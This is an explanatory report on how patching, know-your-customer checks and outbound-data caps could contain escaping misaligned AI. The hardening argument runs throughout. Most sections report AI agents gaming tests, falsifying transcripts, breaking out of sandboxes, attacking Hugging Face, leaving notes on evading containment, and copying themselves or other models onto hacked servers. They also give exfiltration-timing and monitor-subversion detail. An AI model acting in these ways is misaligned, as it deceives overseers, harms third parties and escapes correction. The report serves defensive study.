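# Societal hardening against early, roughly human-level misaligned AI

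## The question and its terms

Societal hardening means making computers, institutions and people outside an AI developer harder to exploit, whoever the attacker is. For example, software companies patch flaws, banks check who their customers are, and careful finance departments call a supplier back before changing the supplier's account details. People developed most of these measures before modern AI, to guard against human criminals and spies. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. How far would the same measures limit such an AI if it tried to act on its own?

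The question is most useful for AI systems of intermediate capability. A weak model would have little success against anyone, and it is hard to say anything reliable about a system that is more capable than every human expert. Roughly human-level AI falls between these extremes. It is comparable to skilled professionals across most computer-based work, though better at some tasks and worse at others. The early window is the period in which the most capable misaligned systems are roughly human-level or only somewhat superhuman. Researchers dispute how much it matters to withstand these systems during that window, given what may follow it.

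A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Compute means the processors, mainly AI chips (GPUs), used to train and run models. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a long series of actions as well as answer questions.

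### Three situations

Since the summer of 2026, the press has used phrases like "rogue AI" and "loss of control" for different kinds of events. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For the study of defenses, it matters a good deal who is able to stop the system.

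An agent that runs without its developer's authorization or oversight is a rogue deployment, which is internal if it runs on the developer's own hardware and external if it runs on anyone else's. Buck Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Redwood Research, 2024) sets out the idea and uses the term more broadly, for any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures, including copies run by thieves or rule-breaking employees. An internal deployment may be hard to notice, but the developer knows where its datacenter is and can shut it down entirely as a last resort. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in this position, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout.

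METR, an organization that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to rise substantially within months, so the finding already describes an older generation of models. METR acknowledges that the companies could withdraw from the exercise silently and redact their own non-public information.

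A model that copies its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission has self-exfiltrated. A human thief could also take the weights. In either case, the developer can no longer shut down that copy, but the owner of the chips it runs on can, because the weights are useless without working chips. That owner may be the thief, a cloud company that has misjudged a customer renting its machines, or a business that has not noticed the intruder on its servers.

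A self-sustaining agent goes further by obtaining its own compute and money, so it needs no human operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could reach this point by losing its dependencies one at a time. At first it is a tool, and its sponsor can end it by revoking its credentials. Once it earns enough to cover its own costs, it no longer needs the sponsor's money, but the company hosting it can still switch it off. Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, removes its reliance on any one host. Finally, the agent learns to change its methods when platforms change their rules, after which no single party can end it.

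Whether a model has left its developer's servers is a separate question from whether it can cover its own costs. An agent could earn money and spend it on a developer's ordinary paid model service, but the weights would stay where they were and the developer could cut it off by closing an account. A stolen model running in a spy agency's datacenter has left its developer's servers, but the agency pays all its costs. A self-sustaining agent also need not be misaligned. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own digital wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. People deployed these agents deliberately. Qu and colleagues count such systems as only partial examples of self-sustaining agents, since most depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, and one change of platform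 policy could shut them down.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written in October, Sourbut (2026) counts breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other people's systems as things AI agents have already done. He still lists full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps close.

### Why an AI needs resources

The largest AI models need several expensive chips working together just to hold their weights in memory, plus electricity for as long as they run. A conventional computer worm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run, because each copy uses whatever laptop it infects. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, starts from this difference in *On the Loose* (September 2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In his view, the cost of running is the only intrinsic property of AI that prevents agents from replicating without limit. People will have to build and enforce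 nearly every other limit on their spread.

For an agent that pays its way, Qu and colleagues write the constraint as a break-even condition over some period, such as a day or a week:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left-hand side is expected revenue. The right-hand side is the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. The paper cites one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker reports running costs of roughly a dollar an hour in some configurations. Running continuously for a week at that price would cost $168, leaving about $32 for the other costs. The two figures belong to different systems, and the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post, so the comparison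 is only a rough indication of how thin the margin can be for honest work at the low end. Better models can do better-paid work, running costs are falling, and an agent does not need to be profitable all the time or at everything.

Crime loosens the constraint further, because an agent that steals compute leaves the victim with the bill. Ball expects many self-sustaining agents to turn to crime because legal online work will pay them only a subsistence wage once enough of them compete for it. But theft can expose the agent, since an unexplained cloud bill or a server running at full load gives the owner a reason to investigate.

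Running costs limit how many copies of a model can run and for how long, but they do little to stop it from getting started. Shlegeris thinks that ten GPUs for an hour could let a model take thousands of unrestricted steps in search of a longer-lasting foothold.

### Hardening as part of societal adaptation

Hardening is a form of adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper contrasts adaptation with measures that change which capabilities exist or who has access to them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or keeping its weights secret. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between building flood defenses and cutting emissions. Adaptation takes the capability as given, which is also the right starting assumption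 for a misaligned AI that its developer has failed to stop.

The framework describes a chain of five events: an AI capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence keeps that use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. In the running example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance), train employees to recognize such emails and restrict who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant misleading documents among the real ones so that a thief gains less (remedy).

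Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to loss of control, but they consider a slow case in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until no human can oversee them. The chain also fits an escaping agent if we allow, as they do, that there may be no human user. Checks on who may rent AI chips then count as avoidance, because they keep the agent from a resource it needs. Patching is defence, and restoring a hijacked network from clean backups is remedy.

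Hardening is a narrower idea that leaves out compensation for victims, limits on automated decisions in government, and most of what the framework says about punishment. Bernardi and colleagues note that avoidance can work by making an act difficult or by threatening whoever commits it. Threats are weak here because prison would not deter software that has spare copies. As a partial substitute, Ball proposes giving every agent a lasting identifier so that banks and platforms could blacklist offenders and freeze their assets, but he adds that nobody is close to having built the system this would require.

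The framework supplies a vocabulary and includes no claim that any particular measure works. It also comes with a caution that societies can be slow to respond. They took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, and the early window may be much shorter than that.

### The steps and the dispute over them

To become a lasting threat outside its developer, a misaligned AI would have to get through most of the following.

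| Step | What the AI needs | Ordinary defense |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the developer's computers | A way out for a very large file | Limits on outgoing data, strict access rights, monitoring |
| Break into other computers | An unpatched flaw, a leaked password or a careless employee | Fast patching, strong logins, barriers between systems |
| Get compute | AI chips to own, rent or hijack | Know-your-customer checks, detection of hijacked servers |
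| Get money and human help | Income, somewhere to keep it, and people willing to act for it | Bank identity checks, fraud detection, confirmation by a second route |
| Survive and grow | New copies faster than defenders remove old ones | Account closures, server takedowns, seizure of funds |

Know-your-customer checks are the identity checks that a bank, cloud company or chip seller makes before serving a customer. Defenses that keep an AI from leaving its developer's computers are the developer's own, so they are not societal hardening in the strict sense. But they are much the same measures any company would take against thieves, and they determine whether the later defenses are tested. The order is only approximate, because agents can break into other companies' systems without moving their weights, and an open-weight model has no developer's computers to leave. Ball also reports meeting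 several people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents on purpose, in which case no escape would be needed.

The case for hardening rests on how much an AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. Shlegeris argues that it would take either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of less remarkable ones. An AI near human level has only the second option, and each action gives someone a chance to catch it. He was writing about a developer's safety measures, and he warns that an AI is much freer once a rogue deployment exists. After that, banks, cloud companies and system administrators have the remaining chances to catch it. Shlegeris also suggests, in a list he labels "hot takes", that precautions against rogue employees and outside hackers might mostly suffice against scheming AIs too. Extended beyond the developer, the claim is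 that the measures that contain human criminals can also contain a human-level adversary.

Societies contain human criminals only loosely, however. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it largely manageable. Societies can tolerate that damage because a gang that gets away with one theft does not become a thousand gangs within days. An AI that steals enough compute might multiply that quickly. Its copies would also work at machine speed, and Ball expects swarms of agents to mix models from different developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies, which would make them very hard to dismantle. Even if each copy were no better than a skilled professional, the whole operation could be unlike anything the police have dealt with.

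The successor problem is that a defense that holds against this year's models may meet much stronger ones next year. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This is one well-placed person's forecast, but if it is roughly right, defenders have until some time in 2027 to finish work that many of them have not started.

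## Leaving the developer's computers

To copy itself out of its developer's systems, a model needs access to its own weights, a way to send out a very large file, and somewhere to put the copy. A model does not automatically have access to its weights just because it runs on the developer's computers. The weights are on the machines that compute the model's next words, while the model's commands usually run on a separate machine that holds only the files for its task. To reach its weights, the model would have to break into the machines that run it or get an employee's permission to read the stored weights.

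A company can make that permission harder to obtain by requiring a second person to approve it. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video commentary from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI had such a rule in May 2026, Google DeepMind planned to introduce one, and there was no known rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. With this rule, an agent that has taken over one employee's account still has to persuade or deceive somebody else.

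A few ordinary hard drives would hold the copy, though running it takes much scarcer hardware. Getting the copy off the developer's computers is harder than finding somewhere to store it.

### How long the copying takes

The copying time $t$ is the size of the file $S$ divided by the rate $r$ at which data can leave:

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

Companies that keep their weights secret rarely publish the file sizes. Participants in one forum discussion assumed 5 terabytes (5 million megabytes), which is good enough for an illustration. Copying the weights would take about 5.8 days at 10 megabytes a second, or about 58 days at 1 megabyte a second. The developer would have to limit the rate to about 0.16 megabytes a second to make the copying take a full year.

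Such limits could work because text takes up little space. Five terabytes holds roughly 800 billion words of English, so a developer could cap the total data leaving its most sensitive machines and still answer many customers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, and that it aimed to use the size of the weights as a security advantage. A developer needs a looser cap if its models produce images or video, or if it regularly moves weights between its own datacenters.

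A cap has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out, or a thief can divide the file among them. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat less capable. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut 5 terabytes to 1.25, which would take about a day and a half to copy at 10 megabytes a second. The delay helps only if somebody notices the traffic before the copy is complete.

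A cap does little to protect small files. A stolen password is a few dozen characters long. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent took a 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account, and even a file of that size would get out in 73 seconds at the faster rate.

### How secure the weights are

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights.

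| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
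| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A misaligned AI doesn't fit this scale well. Hundreds of copies of a roughly human-level model might supply as much labor as a level 4 operation, but they would lack a spy agency's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications. They would also start inside the company, often with an employee's permissions, while most human thieves have to break in first.

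Anthropic said the stronger protections it announced in May 2025 should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and targeted attacks by states from that claim. This falls somewhat short of RAND's level 3. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters because a capable AI agent working against its developer from within closely resembles one. The statement is also more than a year old, and attackers now have much better models to help them.

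OpenAI has more recently described security measures without saying which attackers they would stop. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that after the July incident, the company promised to restrict internet access from its research systems and to control access to weights. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company moved one family of research models into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began replacing the encryption keys. By July 23 staff had reported that every job using those models was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found and shut down another, little-used version from the same family. This suggests that even under close scrutiny, a developer may take days to locate all its weights.

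### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

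The evidence of motive came mostly from cheating. Agents often tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and on one programming task Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts. In another case, described by 80,000 Hours, the same model was told to use a particular AI service, found that the account was out of credit, and went online to find a free model from another provider. Developers usually give agents a fixed amount of computing power, so an agent trained to finish its task by almost any means has a reason to look for more, even if it has no wish for freedom or survival. The companies report much lower rates of cheating, and the high rates appear only when a task is extremely hard or impossible.

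Many agents run with all the permissions of the employee who started them. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a malicious Claude. He judged that the company's monitoring could easily miss any single rogue action. But an agent has to take many actions to achieve much, and Rein estimated that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most, and could then undo most of what it had done. In the meantime, the agent might secure enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

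Agents could start jobs on their employers' machines and hide them from a casual glance, but they were worse at keeping them going. To last for weeks, a deployment would have to maintain its access, set up backups, and leave investigators billing records, network logs and transcripts that were consistent with one another. The agents made elementary errors at this, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous and offering explanations that failed under scrutiny. Rein also wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to subvert Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.7 was also weak at ordinary business. Given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four runs.

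These failures explain why METR judged that a small rogue deployment could start but would not be robust. Much of that reassurance depends on the models' poor judgment, which all of these companies are working to improve. Rein's estimate of days or weeks is also based on one person's stay at one company. And METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims, which were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, to preserve its working relationships.

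### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the other agents and the internet. Two of the models took part in what followed: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity.

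The isolation failed, and from July 8 agents reached the public internet and left messages for one another on an improvised board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code between July 11 and 13. They went from controlling a single process to administering several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

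The agents were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them tasks that nobody could complete as specified. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. They did not submit these answers because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

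The agents coordinated a good deal more than METR's spring report would suggest, though hiding from investigators, the skill that report weighted most, was only a small part of what they attempted. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all minor.

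OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Around May 26, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7. The managers in charge of incident response did not realize at the time how significant the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

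Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its own part in it, contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on its internal accounts, and staff investigating the alert found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, which showed that the two companies had been investigating the same intruder.

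OpenAI then stopped the active tests, disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began to rebuild the affected systems. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model. The attack on Hugging Face had ended nearly two weeks earlier. It had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the outside investigators could not find out why so many ended at once.

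This account of the detection and shutdown comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not examine the company's response. They spent six days on its premises and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

OpenAI's report does not record any agents copying weights or buying replacement compute. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. OpenAI could therefore end the whole operation from its own systems.

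The timing nonetheless shows how much a cap on outgoing data might matter. Eleven days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert of July 19. If they had also had the weights, they could have sent out a 5-terabyte copy in about half that time at 10 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, they would have sent less than a fifth of it by the time of the alert, and a model missing most of its weights does not work.

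### Whether models try to leave

The July agents left their sandboxes to pass a test, and neither report suggests that they were seeking their own weights. There is little evidence that models try to copy themselves without being told to, and most of it comes from staged situations. Futurism describes tests of OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deceptive behavior in AI. When o1 found signs that a newer model would replace it, it tried to copy itself over the replacement in 2% of cases. The press called this self-exfiltration, but a model can copy itself over its successor without leaving the developer's machines.

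The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate itself. That finding predates the models of 2026, and good behavior in a test is hard to interpret when the model may recognize the test. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes later AISI experiments in which researchers gave models the record of a sabotage attempt already under way to see whether they would continue it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But when the researchers asked afterwards, every model classified all the sabotage records as tests, and Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested unprompted in about a fifth of runs.

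Incidents outside formal tests avoid some of this difficulty, though their meaning is often disputed. Several involve agents trying to preserve information. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message store in June 2026, and that some posts concerned keeping information safe in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Notes like these are tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow their transfer. Agents can use them to pass plans to later agents, but the notes cannot run anything by themselves.

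Reuters reported another case, in which an OpenAI agent wrote instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that "future versions" could mean the same agent later in the same task, after it had lost part of its working memory. Agents routinely take notes for that purpose, although the contents of these were very unusual. The case is more serious if the notes were for separate agents working on other tasks, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to determine who they were for.

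On November 18, OpenAI disclosed a newer case that concerns secrecy more than escape. After a reset of its context (the text available to the model), an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

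Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret, because they can include many events that fall far short of an escape. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is an allegation that OpenAI can contest in court.

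This evidence suggests that a model that leaves because leaving helps with a task is a more immediate worry than one that wants to be free for its own sake. The July agents broke into another company for the sake of a score. Similarly, an agent that ran short of computing power might copy its weights to a machine with more of it. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the website Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

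### Agents that stay inside and models already outside

An agent that remains on its developer's hardware already has chips and electricity that the developer pays for. It does not need to rent a server or open a bank account, so it does not face the checks that cloud companies and banks make. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Better security at banks or cloud companies would have made no difference. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. In its report, OpenAI did not give the size of the affected share, but said that customer data and services were unharmed.

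Societal hardening can still protect the outsiders whom such agents attack, and those outsiders can warn others. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, and Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI connect those agents to the break-in. But outsiders would have nothing to report if an internal deployment left them alone. The developer's own monitoring, which AI control research studies, would have to detect it.

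Requiring a second employee's approval and limiting outgoing data cannot contain an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. If a developer later finds that the model is misaligned, it cannot recall the copies. ITPro reports that OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. An attacker with enough chips could then run hundreds of comparable agents without stealing anything from OpenAI.

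## Patched infrastructure

An AI running outside its developer's control could get computers by breaking into them, and software flaws are the most common way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of the intrusions handled in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business, began this way. Owners can fix many of these flaws just by keeping their software up to date, so how quickly they install updates partly determines how far an escaped AI could get.

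### From discovery to installation

A researcher, the software's maker or an attacker discovers a flaw. Once the maker knows about it, the maker writes a correction, called a patch, and a public catalog lists the flaw under an identifier called a CVE number. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the patch. A flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and installation is often the slowest step. The maker writes the patch once, but thousands of organizations have to find every machine that runs the software, check that the patch will not break anything, and restart systems that people may be using. Meanwhile, the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to learn about the flaw and then exploit it on machines that have not been updated.

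The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest edition. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of those attackers are already using, down from 38% a year earlier. The report covers incidents up to October 2025, so it predates most of the recent growth in AI-assisted flaw-hunting.

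Qualys, which sells patch-management software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines were still open to it, compared with 27% the year before, and about 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near term. The median repair time was only 9 days. This is probably compatible with Verizon's figure of 43 days, because a company can fix one machine quickly and still take weeks to reach the last one, which may be the only one an attacker needs.

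Attackers often exploit flaws before defenders can patch them. Kutscher puts the start of exploitation at an average of 7 days before the patch comes out. In 2018, it was an average of 63 days after, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a less alarming figure. Among flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of use was 80 days. Attackers had used 23% of these flaws on or before the day of publication.

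The two figures differ partly because a few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone else knew of them can pull an average below zero without moving the median much. Another reason is that VulnCheck counts from publication, whereas Mandiant counts from the patch. Both count only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck added about 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVEs. Faster patching could have stopped many of the attacks that came after publication, though not the earlier ones.

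Victims take a median of 14 days to discover an intrusion, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions of both kinds went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. In 14% of all cases, the attackers themselves told the victim, as extortionists have to. A misaligned AI trying to keep running would have no reason to reveal itself, so espionage is probably a better comparison than extortion.

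One tool that spies use to keep access to a network stayed hidden for an average of 393 days on equipment such as routers, which cannot run normal security software. Many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so they could not reconstruct how such an intruder got in. A large model could not run on a router, but it could leave a small program there and use it to regain access to the network after the owner removed the model.

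### The Palisade self-replication study

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has tested whether models can break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one instruction and no further human help. The agent had to attack a web application on another machine, obtain login details, copy over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests while running on the new machine.

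The researchers built the targets themselves and gave each a single, simple flaw. The flaws were of four common types, including a login check that an attacker could bypass and a database that accepted commands from outsiders. The success rates below are for one of these targets.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
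| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The rates that exclude refusals are more relevant to misaligned AI, since a model pursuing its own plan would not refuse to carry it out. Refusals matter more when a person gives the order, but even then they offer weak protection with open-weight models such as Qwen, because anyone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is imprecise because it comes from only 36 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 90%.

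Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's, and the 81% measures how well Claude can break in and install a model. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. A closed model could use the same method to set up open-weight helpers elsewhere, but they would have Qwen's abilities rather than its own.

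Anthropic's models found breaking in easier than getting a copy working. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving large files and getting a model to start, which is ordinary system administration. Defenders can't expect that work to stay difficult for AI, because developers want their models to be good at it.

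The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one high-end GPU. Qwen3.6-27B started on the Canadian machine, broke into the American one and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three targets had different flaws. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the researchers then stopped it. This was a single completed chain, so it gives no success rate. In a more controlled version with the larger Qwen model, copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second target and 6% on the third.

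Real servers would usually be harder to attack than the test machines, which had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. The test machines also stored login details inside the web application, which real servers rarely do. The agents never had to search for a target, because the researchers named it in the instructions. In the chain, the researchers had set up each machine in advance so that this name led to the next one.

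An AI spreading on its own would have to find servers that it could reach and exploit, and that had enough GPU memory to run it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few machines on the public internet qualify. But the software installed on such machines is a growing source of flaws. Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products that were first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, including some in tools for building models and running agents.

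The study shows that current models can carry out the whole sequence when the break-in is easy, and how quickly defenders would have to react. It gives little information about how often a break-in would be easy. Copying a 119-gigabyte model, starting it and running a GPU at full load all leave traces that an alert owner could spot, although companies that work with AI do the same things every day.

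### The spread threshold

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease its reproduction number, $R$. For an AI that spreads by breaking into computers, a simple version is

$$R = n \times v \times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of suitable computers, or hosts, that a copy tries before it is removed, $v$ is the share of those hosts that are vulnerable, and $s$ is the share of attacks on vulnerable hosts that produce a working copy. The population of copies tends to grow if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1.

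Suppose each copy tries 1,000 hosts, 1% of them are vulnerable, and 20% of attacks on vulnerable hosts succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each copy then produces an average of $R = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 2$ new copies, so one copy leads to two, then four, and after ten rounds about a thousand. If patching reduces the vulnerable share to 0.4%, $R$ falls to 0.8. A hundred escaped copies would then produce 80 more, then 64, and so on, for an eventual total of about 500 including the original hundred.

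So societies could stop this kind of spread without making every computer secure. The effects of moderate improvements to several defenses also multiply. Patching lowers $v$, while strong logins and barriers between systems lower $s$. Faster detection lowers $n$, because a copy has less time to try new hosts. Cutting each of the three by a quarter would lower $R$ in the example from 2 to 0.84. Faster detection alone would be enough if owners found each copy in 5 days instead of 14, which would cut the number of hosts tried to about 360 and $R$ to about 0.7.

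The weak point in this argument is that the vulnerable share can jump overnight. Suppose 10% of suitable hosts run the same program and somebody discovers a serious flaw in it. At first all of those hosts are vulnerable, and $R$ in the example rises to 20. If their owners then patch at the rate in Qualys's records, 3.5% of all suitable hosts would still be vulnerable after four weeks, giving an $R$ of 7. Even the 9% of affected machines that nobody fixes in the near term would keep $R$ at 1.8. At Palisade's pace of about an hour per copy, an AI could go through many rounds of copying in those four weeks.

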